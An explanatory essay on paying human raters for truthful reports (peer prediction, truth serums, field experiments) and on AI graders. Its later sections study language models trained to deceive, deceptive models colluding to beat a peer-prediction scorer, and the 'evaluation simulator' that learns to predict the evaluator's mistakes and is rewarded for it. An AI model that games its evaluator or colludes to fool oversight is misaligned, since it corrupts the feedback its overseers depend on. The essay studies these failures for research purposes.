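Honesty is better in both rows. A rater who has seen a flaw still thinks her peer will probably disagree. But reporting "flaw" now counts as predicting only a 43% chance that the peer will agree, which is exactly what she believes. She doesn't have to do this calculation herself if she trusts the developer to do it correctly.

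Such a rule is incentive compatible, meaning that honesty is in an evaluator's interest if her peers are honest too. That condition makes incentive compatibility weaker than strategyproofness.

The developer can also encourage effort by multiplying the payments until the gain from reading a response outweighs the effort, but here the multiplier has to be large. A rater who reports "no flaw" without reading the response expects to lose 0.144 points, while one who reads it and reports honestly expects to lose 0.127. If she values the effort of reading at a dollar, each point of loss has to cost her about $60. An honest report of "no flaw" would then cost her $47 whenever the peer reported a flaw. The developer can add a base payment to cover such losses, which leaves her incentives unchanged but raises the total cost.

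### When everyone gives the same answer

Suppose all raters stop reading the responses and always report "no flaw". Each report implies a 12% chance that the peer will report a flaw, but the peer never does, so the loss is 0.12², or 0.014. The average loss when everyone is honest is 0.127. A single rater who went back to reporting flaws would lose 0.184 each time she reported one. Nobody gains by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium, but it is uninformative because the reports no longer depend on the responses.

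*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) explains that developers can't in general avoid uninformative equilibria if they compare reports only with one another. According to the paper, Miller and colleagues had argued that raters would probably settle on honesty because they have few chances to communicate and may prefer to be truthful. But raters who flag only 17% of responses can discover that "no flaw" is the usual answer with almost no communication.

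Other equilibria lie between honesty and silence. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) shows that peer prediction with two possible reports always has between seven and nine equilibria. The paper's formulas give seven for the chatbot example. In one of them, raters hide 36% of the flaws they see and never deliberately report a flaw they didn't see. Their average loss is 0.097, so this also pays better than honesty.

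A developer can choose the payments to make a particular bad equilibrium less attractive. Suppose it pays each rater $1 when both report a flaw, 20 cents when neither does, and nothing when they disagree. Honest reporting is still an equilibrium, and honest raters earn 22 cents each on average, while raters who never report a flaw earn 20. But raters who always report a flaw now earn $1 each.

Kong and colleagues therefore first choose payments under which honesty earns more than any other informative equilibrium. Then they fine a rater whenever all the other raters give the same report. Her own report can't affect the fine, so the fine doesn't change which answer is best for her. In an uninformative equilibrium, everyone pays the fine every time because all the raters give the same report.

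Honest raters sometimes pay the fine because they may all agree. In the chatbot example, nine honest raters all report "no flaw" about 35% of the time, so a rater in a group of ten would often pay. In a group of 30, she would pay about 4% of the time. The method therefore needs enough raters to make honest unanimity rare. Kong and colleagues calculate that 30 are enough in one fairly unfavourable case, and note that with two raters it is impossible to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. Needing many raters conflicts with debate's aim of relying on very few human judgements.

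Jurca and Faltings (2009) designed payments that work with as few as four raters, by comparing each report with all the others. Gao and colleagues give an example in which a rater earns most by agreeing with most of her peers but not all of them. If everyone gives the same answer, each rater earns $0.15, while honest raters earn $0.50 on average. Another of their examples removes the equilibria in which everyone gives the same answer, because a rater in a unanimous group can earn more by switching. But it leaves a different uninformative equilibrium, in which three raters always give one answer and the fourth always gives the other. This equilibrium is harder to reach without communication.

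### Rules that don't need the probabilities

All these versions of peer prediction require the developer to know how common flaws are and how often raters notice them. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) names this requirement as one of two main obstacles to using peer prediction in practice. The other is that there are other equilibria, which may pay as much as honesty or more. Two later approaches get the missing information from the raters.

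Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how other people will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = log(actual share of the answer / average predicted share)

An answer scores higher the more its actual share of the panel exceeds the average predicted share. Suppose a large panel judges a flawed response. About 80% of the raters see the flaw and predict that 43% of the panel will report one. The other 20% predict 12%. The geometric average of these predictions is 33%, so "flaw" is much more common than predicted and scores 0.88, while "no flaw" scores −1.14. A separate score rewards raters for accurate predictions.

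A rater doesn't know in advance whether the response is really flawed. If she has seen a flaw, she expects to score 0.26 by reporting it and −0.50 by keeping quiet, so she does best to report it even though she expects to be in the minority. If everyone always says "no flaw" and predicts that everyone else will, the answer is exactly as common as predicted and scores zero. But the serum requires more from raters, and Kong and colleagues point out that its guarantee requires an infinitely large panel, which real panels can only approximate.

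Another approach, from Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), uses raters' answers to several similar tasks. In its simplest form,

score = agreement on the same response − agreement on different responses

The subtraction removes the agreement that raters would reach just by giving the usual answer. Two honest raters agree 80.6% of the time when they rate the same response. When they rate different responses, they still agree 71.8% of the time, because both usually say "no flaw". Their average score is the difference, 0.088. Raters who always say "no flaw" agree 100% of the time in both cases, so they score zero.

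*Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) describes multi-task rules as paying for mutual information, a measure of how much one rater's reports reveal about another's. A rater who ignores what she saw or adds random mistakes can only reduce it. Relabelling doesn't reduce it, so raters who all swap "flaw" and "no flaw" score as well as honest ones. Raters would find it hard to coordinate this swap, and a developer would easily notice it.

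Copying the same AI assistant is a more serious problem. Suppose all the raters consult one chatbot, which flags 17% of responses, and report whatever it says. The results for the example would be:

| Rule | Everyone honest | Everyone says "no flaw" | Everyone copies one assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement pay (chance of a match) | 0.806 | 1 | 1 |
| Peer prediction (average loss, so lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.014 | 0.067 |
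| Multi-task score | 0.088 | 0 | 0.282 |
| Truth serum (score for the answer) | 0.073 | 0 | 0 |

The multi-task rule pays raters who copy the assistant about three times as much as honest raters. The copiers' reports vary from response to response and agree perfectly, so each reveals a great deal about the others. Raters could get the same advantage by using any cue that is easy to check, such as flagging the longest responses. The theory assumes that raters' reports are linked only by what they learn from judging the response. The truth serum is more resistant to copying because raters who expect everyone to copy the assistant are not surprised by the result.

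### What the rules assume about raters

Basic peer prediction needs the rater to share the developer's beliefs about the task. Suppose the chatbot has improved, and she thinks that only 3% of responses are flawed, while the developer still assumes 10%. When she sees a flaw, she expects her peer to report one with probability 0.24. The developer would infer a probability of 0.12 if she reported "no flaw" and 0.43 if she reported "flaw". Because 0.24 is closer to 0.12, she expects to earn more by reporting "no flaw". Miller and colleagues suggest that raters could also report their general beliefs, preferably before they see the item. This would help, but it would make the raters' job more complicated.

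They also acknowledge that raters could collude. The developer can make this harder by choosing each rater's peer at random after the reports are in. This works against two friends who plan to match their reports, but not against a habit shared by the whole group. The developer can also look for suspicious patterns and bring in an outside expert, although this again requires someone who can judge the work.

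These payment rules also depend on raters caring only about their pay. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) notes that research on such rules assumes people don't benefit from how anyone uses their information. Lehmann makes the same assumption and treats an adviser who cares about the final decision as a separate problem that needs different mechanisms.

Miller and colleagues propose handling conflicts of interest by raising the payments until they outweigh the rater's other interests. Suppose a reviewer at an AI company loses a $5,000 launch bonus if she reports a flaw. When she sees one, reporting it reduces her expected loss by 0.098 points, so each point has to cost her more than $51,000 to offset the bonus. If she reported the flaw and her peer missed it, she would lose over $9,000. Few reviewers or developers would agree to such a contract.

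If a reviewer's peers have the same launch bonus as she does, no peer-prediction payment is large enough to make her report truthfully. She expects them to keep quiet, so she does best under the payment rule by keeping quiet too, and a larger payment gives her more reason to do so. Peer prediction can correct for one reviewer's private interest if the others are disinterested, but when they all share that interest, it adds to the pressure to keep quiet.

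Even disinterested raters may dislike risk, which can distort their reports. Miller and colleagues suggest paying them in lottery tickets, so that a better score raises their chance of winning a fixed prize. Raters also have to believe that honesty pays, but few could check the proof, and an honest rater will sometimes lose money by chance. Miller and colleagues propose that independent experts or auditors vouch for the system.

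### Errors that all raters share

Suppose the chatbot makes a mistake that looks like good work to nearly everyone, such as citing a convincing but irrelevant study. Honest raters report "no flaw" and their reports match, so peer prediction pays them as well as if they had been right. The developer has no separate record of the truth, so it can reward only what similarly informed peers would report.

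The payments also discourage anyone who does spot the mistake, the evaluator scalable oversight most needs to hear from. An expert who knows the study expects her peers to report a flaw only by false alarm, with probability 0.10. This is close to the 0.12 implied by "no flaw", so even if she is certain the response is wrong, she expects to lose 0.09 by approving it and 0.20 by reporting the flaw.

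The truth serum can help if enough other people know what she knows. Suppose 30% of a panel recognise the mistake and predict that 30% will report it, while everyone else predicts 5%. The geometric mean of the predictions is about 9%, so the minority's answer is more common than predicted and scores well. But if she is the only one who knows the study, her report won't make the answer surprisingly common.

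Better information for the other raters could change her incentives. If a debate first shows them why the study is irrelevant, most can confirm the mistake for themselves. She then expects them to report it, and the same payment rule rewards her for reporting it. But if the debate persuades most of them that the study is relevant, she earns more by agreeing with them.

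## Do such payments make real people truthful?

Payments meant to reward honesty have made people more truthful in some experiments and less truthful in others. They have worked best on people who already had a reason to lie. Where most people would have been honest for a flat fee, they sometimes led people to look for a more profitable answer.

### A game in which players learned to agree

Gao and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to play a peer-prediction game about trick-or-treating. A group of children visits one of two houses without knowing which. M&M's make up 20% of the sweets at one house and 70% at the other, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly gets one sweet. A clown then asks each child what they got and pays the children according to how their answers compare. The sweet stands for a rater's private impression of an item, since a child who gets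 M&M's has some reason to think the others did too.

Players stayed in the same group of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they could see a summary of the group's earlier claims. Each player was paid a $1 fee plus a bonus equal to her average reward per round, which could range from 10 cents to $1.50. There were 1,988 participants, including some who played alone for a flat rate.

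Under the first payment rule, a player earned $1.50 if she and a randomly chosen partner both claimed M&M's, $1.20 if both claimed gummy bears, and much less if they disagreed. Players in honest groups could expect to earn 91 cents each. In about 46% of the games, every player was claiming M&M's by the end, whatever sweets they had received.

| Payment rule | Games that settled on fixed answers | Games that settled on honesty | Players honest throughout |
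|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on M&M's pays most | 46% (all say M&M's) | About 5% | 15% |
| Either kind of agreement pays the same | 36% (all say gummy bears) | Under 4% | Not reported |
| Unanimous players gain by switching | Under 5% | None | 20% |
| Unanimity pays very little | Under 2% | None | 16% |
| Flat 90 cents a round, playing alone | Does not apply | Does not apply | Two-thirds |

The second rule was supposed to make coordination harder, because both answers paid the same. Many groups chose gummy bears anyway, and players said afterwards that they had picked them because they were slightly more common overall, at 55% of the sweets.

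The third and fourth rules compared each claim with those of three partners. This discouraged unanimity, as intended, but no group settled on honesty. Under the third rule, more than half of the players answered almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what it rewarded.

Players on flat pay were far more honest than players under any of these rules. But they also played alone and never saw anyone else's claims, so some of the difference may come from having nobody to coordinate with. The instructions also told players that they could claim either sweet and that the clown couldn't check, which made misreporting an ordinary move in the game.

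Lehmann adds that honesty took no effort here, which favours flat pay. Players only had to repeat what was on the screen. If a rater on flat pay has to read several thousand lines of code before she has anything to report, she might not bother.

### Neighbours with money at stake

Two field studies in India involved people who had a reason to lie. In *Paying for the Truth*, Roth and Rigol (2016) asked farmers to report on their neighbours and told them that the reports would determine cash prizes. Farmers who were not paid for accuracy lied in favour of family and friends.

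Paying farmers for accuracy improved their reports. Basing the payments only on other farmers' reports, a method called peer prediction, worked about as well as basing them on later checks. Roth and Rigol also estimate that telling the truth was actually in the farmers' best interests under one version of peer prediction, the robust Bayesian truth serum, which adapts Prelec's serum to small groups.

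*Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2020) used the same serum with 1,345 owners of very small businesses in the city of Amravati. The owners met in groups of about five neighbours and ranked one another on profits, income and assets. The researchers told half the owners that the rankings were only for research, and the other half that the rankings would help decide who received grants of $100, roughly six weeks' profit for an average owner.

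The correlation between the rankings and the true figures was 30–34% lower when grants were at stake. Some randomly chosen groups also received payments under the truth serum. These payments made people's reports about other members substantially more accurate and reduced favouritism towards family and close friends, but did little to improve the accuracy of people's reports about themselves.

The "true" figures came from surveys of the same business owners, so they contain errors too. The exact percentages may also have changed since the 2020 version of the paper, because *Online Appendix for Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2021) lists a correction dated August 2023.

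### Why did the results differ?

The players and the business owners differed most obviously in their motive to lie. A player holding gummy bears had no reason to claim M&M's until the payment rule gave her one. Two-thirds of players were also honest on flat pay, which limited the room for improvement. The business owners had a reason to lie because their relatives wanted a grant, and paying for accuracy gave the owners a competing reason to be honest.

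The business owners also had little chance to coordinate, because they reported behind a privacy screen at a meeting whose purpose they hadn't known in advance. The Mechanical Turk players had 20 or 30 rounds to discover what their partners were doing. If the owners, who knew each other well, had to repeat the exercise every year, they could easily agree on their answers beforehand, and the results might look more like the game's.

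The owners also lied to benefit different people, since each favoured her own friends and family. An owner who exaggerated her cousin's prospects could expect others in the group to contradict her. Neither field study tested people who all gain from the same lie, as employees with a shared launch bonus might.

None of these experiments separately varied the motive, the number of rounds and the chance to coordinate, so it isn't clear which mattered most. Paid raters partly resemble both groups. They judge item after item for the same client, as the players did, but a developer can prevent them from seeing one another's answers.

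### Explaining the payment can backfire

A payment rule can distort people's reports even when it compares them with the truth. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) studied the binarized scoring rule, a popular way to pay people for stating probabilities. The rule pays in chances to win a prize, like the lottery tickets that Miller and colleagues suggest for raters who dislike risk.

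The researchers gave undergraduates in Pittsburgh a very easy task. A computer picked a red or a blue urn, and the screen showed the probability that it had picked red, such as 8 in 10. The first question asked the student how likely red was. If she reported a probability of q, her chance of winning $8 was 1 − (1 − q)² when the urn was red and 1 − q² when it was blue.

When the true probability is 80%, her options include:

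| Reported probability of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The researchers told every student that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning. One group of about 60 students also saw the odds for each possible report, and they gave a false answer 42% of the time, compared with 22% in a group of about the same size that didn't see the odds. When the true probability wasn't 50%, the rates were 53% and 20%.

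Students who saw the odds tended to move their answers towards 50%. The table shows why this is tempting. Changing the report from 80% to 70% lowers the chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if it is blue. The overall chance falls by only one point, which is worth 8 cents. One student wrote that staying near 50% secured a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the computer had picked.

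A calculator that worked out the overall chance helped somewhat, reducing false answers to 40% when the true probability wasn't 50%. Students in another group started without the odds but saw after each round what their answers had earned. Their rate of false answers rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two. Danz and colleagues also offered people the same odds as a plain choice between gambles, with no mention of beliefs, and most didn't choose the one with the best overall chance. The students' errors therefore had more to do with the odds than with confusion about the question.

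Distortions of this kind can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. As in the original, men were more overconfident than women when participants didn't see the odds, and this helped explain the gap in entry. The difference in confidence disappeared when participants saw the odds.

These results show that explaining the payment in detail can undermine it. They don't show that paying for accuracy is worse than not paying, because all the students who stated beliefs about the urns faced the same payment rule. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviewed other experimental tests and concluded more broadly that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*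 (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, 2025) confirmed the pull towards 50%, but by reanalysing the original data rather than running a new experiment.

The pull towards the middle would matter most for rare, serious flaws. A reviewer who thinks a program has a 1% chance of failing but says 11% lowers her chance of winning the prize by only one percentage point. A developer that took her answer literally would think the risk was eleven times as high as she believes it is.

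### Promising that honesty pays

A developer could hide the details of the payment rule and tell raters that honest answers earn the most. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 payment rules for reports that nobody can verify, and found that most experiments on the Bayesian truth serum do this. He calls it the intimidation method because it depends on people believing the promise, which would work equally well with no payment rule behind it.

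Lehmann concludes that the promise produces a small but reliable improvement in accuracy, though some individual results are larger. In experiments by Weaver and Prelec in 2013, people said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Paying them for each name they said they recognised led them to claim more of the invented names, but the promise removed nearly all of this effect. In another test, people who had to give real money gave 44% of their earnings. People answering hypothetically said they would give 77%, or 47% if they had heard the promise.

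Other results were weaker. Barrage and Lee asked students in 2010 to vote on donations to public goods. When the donations were real, 40% voted in favour, compared with 81% when they were hypothetical. The promise reduced the hypothetical figure only to 66%, and worked only on women and inexperienced participants. Baillon and colleagues found in 2022 that the promise made no difference to how people answered ordinary survey questions about their health and well-being, where they presumably had little reason to lie.

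In the experiment closest to AI labelling, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared several incentive schemes for online raters judging the quality of content. According to Lehmann, raters who heard the promise were more accurate than raters paid under a proper scoring rule, and the difference was highly significant. Gao and colleagues note that these raters read a description of the truth serum, which asks people to predict others' answers. Thinking about how others would judge the content may have made them more careful, so the gain in accuracy needn't have come from greater honesty.

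The promise that honesty pays best may stop working over time. Under the truth serum, it is true only if other people are honest and the theory's assumptions hold, and the developer can't guarantee either. Lehmann cites a 2019 study in which honest participants did not earn the most. A survey respondent will probably never find this out, but a rater who sees her pay every week for a year might.

There is less evidence about the payment rules themselves. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people who heard no promise but saw their truth-serum scores after each answer gradually claimed to recognise fewer invented names. A related rule slightly improved the data in two other studies, one of students grading each other's work and one of online workers. The researchers had explained the rule's basic features, but it is unclear how well people understood them.

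A simpler approach did better in a trial by Karger and colleagues, who recruited 1,284 people through Prolific for ten forecasting tasks. They paid one group for accuracy and another for coming close to the predictions of "superforecasters", people with a strong forecasting record. Both groups were more accurate than a third group that received flat pay, and they did not differ significantly from each other. People paid to match the superforecasters spent as long on the questions and consulted as many sources as people paid for accuracy.

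A developer could similarly pay ordinary raters for matching a small panel of experts. However, the superforecasters were themselves paid for accuracy, which required a known outcome to check their forecasts against. As with any payment for agreement, raters would also have a reason to leave out anything they knew that the experts didn't.

Lehmann judges the evidence for all these rules "sparse and generally weak" and doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. He blames their complexity, which makes them hard to explain and therefore hard to test.

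### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The most convincing evidence that incentives can change what professionals report comes from a reform of pollution audits that involved much more than a payment formula. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants must submit an audit every year. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client.

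Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants. The experiment lasted two years and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900 at the time. This was enough to cover the work. Other plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, less than a full set of measurements usually cost.
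- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements in unannounced visits, called backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the rest 35,000.

The researchers also ran backchecks at some of the other plants, without telling the auditors, to see what happened without the reform. About 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, while the backchecks found only 19% in that range. Many auditors had apparently made up a passing number instead of taking a measurement.

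The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest people. The plants' pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters cut their emissions.

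Duflo and colleagues made all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They had too few plants to test the changes separately and doubted that some would work alone. For example, a plant that still chose its auditor could keep looking for a lenient one, even if the fee came from a central fund.

Auditors under the new rules were already reporting more pollution in the first year, before accuracy pay began, so the other changes together must have had some effect. When accuracy pay started, reported pollution at these plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that accuracy pay had a further effect, provided that nothing else changed at the same time.

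The evidence for backchecks alone is weaker. Auditors who had recently been backchecked at one of the other plants reported more accurately at plants of that kind afterwards, presumably because they realised that someone might check there too. No comparable evidence isolates the effect of random assignment or central payment. The improvement should therefore be attributed to the package as a whole, with accuracy pay the best-supported single part.

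### What carries over to AI feedback

An AI company that hires people to decide whether its own model is safe to release is in a similar position to the Gujarat plants. Like the plants, it may want a favourable answer, and an evaluator who disappoints it may not get more work. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from an independent fund would weaken the link between an evaluator's answer and future work, and neither step requires anyone to know the right answer.

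Ordinary labelling is different because the developer normally wants accurate data, but a flat fee can still discourage careful work. Auditors whose clients paid less than the cost of measuring often didn't measure, and raters whose flat fee doesn't cover the last five minutes of a task have a similar reason to guess. Higher pay may not be enough without checks. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

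Backchecks and accuracy pay are harder to copy. The engineering colleges that did the backchecks had no stake in the result and had instruments to measure the same chimney or outlet. A developer can do something similar for a refund program by giving a second team a week to test it. But if nobody knows how to evaluate a research plan, a second team can only add another opinion.

The peer-prediction rules in the Indian field studies set payments without using the true answers, which makes them look more suitable for such a plan. But the researchers needed those answers to test whether the rules worked, and they could get them because the questions were about ordinary facts, such as a neighbour's income. People may also answer more carefully when they suspect that someone could check. Success on these questions is therefore limited evidence that the rules would work on questions that the evaluator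 knows nobody can check.

The people in these studies could also easily find the truth if they wanted to report it. Players could see their sweets, students could read the probability on the screen, and auditors could take a sample. But an evaluator of a very capable AI system may be unable to find a flaw in its work, however well she is paid.

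## Does replacing human evaluators with AI remove the problem?

AI developers now use models to grade much of the output that people once graded. This removes some causes of inaccurate feedback, such as fatigue and pay per task. But people still supply many of the examples a grading model learns from, write the principles it applies, and decide whether to trust it. Their motives can affect the result at each of these points.

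### How developers use AI graders

Anthropic has trained its Claude models partly on AI feedback since 2023. The feedback follows a "constitution", a document describing how the company wants Claude to behave. In January 2026, Anthropic said that Claude uses this document to produce training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses. These rankings serve the same purpose as a human rater's comparisons, and Anthropic can use them to train later versions of Claude.

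Anthropic still hires people too, according to its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report published alongside the model. It recruits them through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI still had contractors rating ChatGPT's answers in September.

For long outputs, researchers often give the grader a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a typical version for AI agents that write research reports. A language model, not a person, reads the report and scores it from 0 to 4 on each criterion, and the weighted average becomes the main part of the agent's reward. For example, if three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a report scores 4, 2 and 0 on them, the scores are 1, 0.5 and 0 as fractions of the maximum. This part of the reward is then (3 × 1 +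 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 6, or about 0.67.

### What an AI grader fixes

An AI grader isn't paid, so it has no financial reason to skim. Unlike a human reviewer, it doesn't need higher pay to stay alert as errors become rarer. It also costs much less. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) report that a small model can grade another model's answers to about 37,000 questions in 10 to 30 hours on a single graphics processor. A person spending six minutes on each answer would need 3,700 hours.

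AI graders are also easier to test than human raters. They have their own biases, such as favouring longer answers or whichever answer comes first, but a developer can measure the order bias by showing a grader 10,000 pairs in both orders and counting how often the verdict changes. A human rater would get tired, might remember the pairs, and might behave differently once she realised it was a test.

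These are real advantages, and they mostly concern effort. If a developer's main problem is that contractors guess when they run out of time, a decent AI grader may well give better labels.

### Where human motives still enter

AI graders are often still trained or checked against human preferences. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write a rubric for each question and rewards it when the rubric scores the report that human annotators preferred above the one they rejected. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses a similar check, refining or discarding any AI-written rubric that fails to reproduce the original preference label. This check is meant to catch the AI's own odd biases, but it is only as reliable as the labels.

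The rater in the refund example preferred the tidy program despite its double-refund bug. A rubric that tests whether the program refunds each customer only once would favour the other program, contradict her label and fail the check, while one that rewards clear comments and a neat layout would pass. One such label among thousands does little harm. But if many raters made the same choice, whether through haste or because they thought the developer liked tidy code, the grader would apply their preference to every program it scored. The written criterion would also look more carefully considered than the raters' choices were.

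Developers can take labels from other models instead of human evaluators. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a grader trained on the median scores of several frontier models. Taking the median filters out one model's odd score, but not a mistake that most of the models share. Those models may also have learned from human preferences at an earlier stage, so human influence may remain, though it is harder to trace.

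The people who write the principles have interests too. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names five people as authors, along with "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Anthropic also asked outside experts for comments. If a company wrote a principle that favoured replies likely to keep customers subscribed, its AI grader could apply that principle to millions of comparisons. But outsiders can read a published constitution and object to it, which they can't do with a contractor's private reasons for choosing one reply over another.

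Whether this counts as inaccurate feedback depends on what the developer wants from its raters. If raters are there to extend the designers' judgement, as in Coyne's first model, an AI grader that applies the designers' principles consistently may do the job better than human raters. But a grader that has to judge whether a program works can't find bugs by applying principles about honesty and helpfulness.

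Finally, someone has to decide whether the grader, or the model trained with it, is good enough. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on an earlier Claude model's system card, complains that Anthropic has automated more and more of its evaluation. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risks, with no expert red-teaming (specialists trying to get dangerous help from the model) and no trials with human participants. It reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable than Claude Mythos 5, which it had already assessed.

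That may be a sensible use of experts' time, but it is a judgement by the company that wants to release the model. Anthropic makes another such judgement more cautiously. It says it can't be fully confident whether models like Opus 5 could significantly help people with basic training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, so it applies the safeguards as if they could. This default leaves less room for wishful thinking, because the company can't skip the precautions when it is uncertain.

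### Scoring models by how well they predict each other

A more ambitious idea is to do without a trusted grader altogether. Qiu and colleagues adapt peer prediction, which pays people for reports that help predict other people's reports, and use it to score language models. The models that answer questions are called participants. A separate model, the expert, may be far weaker and only has to estimate probabilities. The method works like this:

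1. Several participants answer the same question.
2. The expert estimates how likely one participant, the target, was to give the answer it gave.
3. The expert reads the answer of another participant, the source, and estimates the probability again.
4. The source earns the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.
5. The participants swap roles until each has been scored as a source against every target, with every expert.

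Suppose the expert first gives the target's answer a probability of 20%. If the source's answer raises this to 40%, the source scores log(0.4) − log(0.2), or 0.69. If a misleading answer from the source lowers it to 10%, the source scores −0.69. Real answers run to hundreds of words, so their probabilities are tiny, but only the ratio between the probabilities affects the score.

The source doesn't have to agree with the target. A good answer from the source can help the expert predict a bad one from the target, because someone who solves a tricky problem correctly can often guess where others will go wrong. The expert model also supplies the probabilities that a developer would need to know in advance to use basic peer prediction with people.

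Qiu and colleagues tested the method in training, using 37,079 questions from 85 fields. They first made Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. The scoring used only one expert, a model about 60 times smaller with 135 million parameters, and did not use the correct answers. The larger model regained most of the accuracy it had lost. It did better than versions trained on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters.

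Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold, and it even tended to work better as the gap widened. They compare the expert to a juror, who relies more on a witness's testimony when less able to work out the answer alone. An honest witness then helps more, and a dishonest one does more damage.

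The detailed results are less tidy:

| Expert | Models being scored | Questions on which the honest version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM, 0.36 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 80% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 80% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 44% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Mistral, 7 billion | 53% |

The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to about zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In another test, scores from a 7-billion-parameter peer-prediction expert were negatively correlated with correctness, while an ordinary judge of that size did better than any of the peer-prediction experts. Qiu and colleagues advise developers to try several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keep the best one. A person must then assume that this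 expert will also perform well on questions without known answers.

If all the models share the same prior beliefs, honest answers from everyone provably form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher reward. If their beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately each model's best choice if the pools of participants and experts are large and represent the same population.

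These theorems cover one participant that deceives on its own. Qiu and colleagues state that the theorems don't cover collusion, and their experiments show why this matters. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the method penalised deceptive models when they were a minority but rewarded them when two or three of the four were deceptive. A much smaller expert gave better results, though they were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

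Copies of one model may give the same wrong answer without communicating, because they have the same weights. The expert can then predict each copy's mistake from another's, and both earn a good score. Using different model families should help, and Qiu and colleagues found similar trends with participants from three families. But developers who train on similar data may build similar mistakes into all of them.

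### When a model learns the evaluator's mistakes

Peer prediction gives a model a reason to be honest while somebody is scoring it, but developers also need honest answers after training, when there may be no score. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that AI training differs from ordinary payment design in this respect. An auctioneer takes the bidders' wants as given and sets rules that make truthful bids pay, whereas a developer is trying to shape what the model pursues, including when honesty isn't rewarded.

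Christiano, Cotra and Xu asked in 2021 how to train a capable AI system to report what it believes about facts its developers cannot observe. In one analysis of this problem, the world is represented as a diagram of variables linked by cause and effect, and an answer is honest if it is the one the system considers most likely. The evaluator rewards an answer when it matches her own best guess.

Suppose an AI system labels programs as correct or faulty. 10% of the training programs contain a timing bug that the evaluator never recognises, and she judges the rest correctly. A system that reports the truth earns the reward 90% of the time, while one that predicts her verdict earns it every time, because it labels the programs with timing bugs as correct. Friedl and colleagues call the second system an evaluation simulator.

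Suppose the evaluator is again wrong about 10% of programs, but at random. Nobody can predict which ones, so a truthful system still earns the reward 90% of the time and no other strategy does better. The system would be rewarded for dishonesty if it could learn to predict the mistakes.

Friedl and colleagues prove two main results:

- If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every "robustly capable" system will be an evaluation simulator. Such a system always finds the policy that earns the most, however conditions change.
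- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. Honest reporting and predicting her verdict earn the same reward in training, so a method that has no preference between equally capable systems could produce either.

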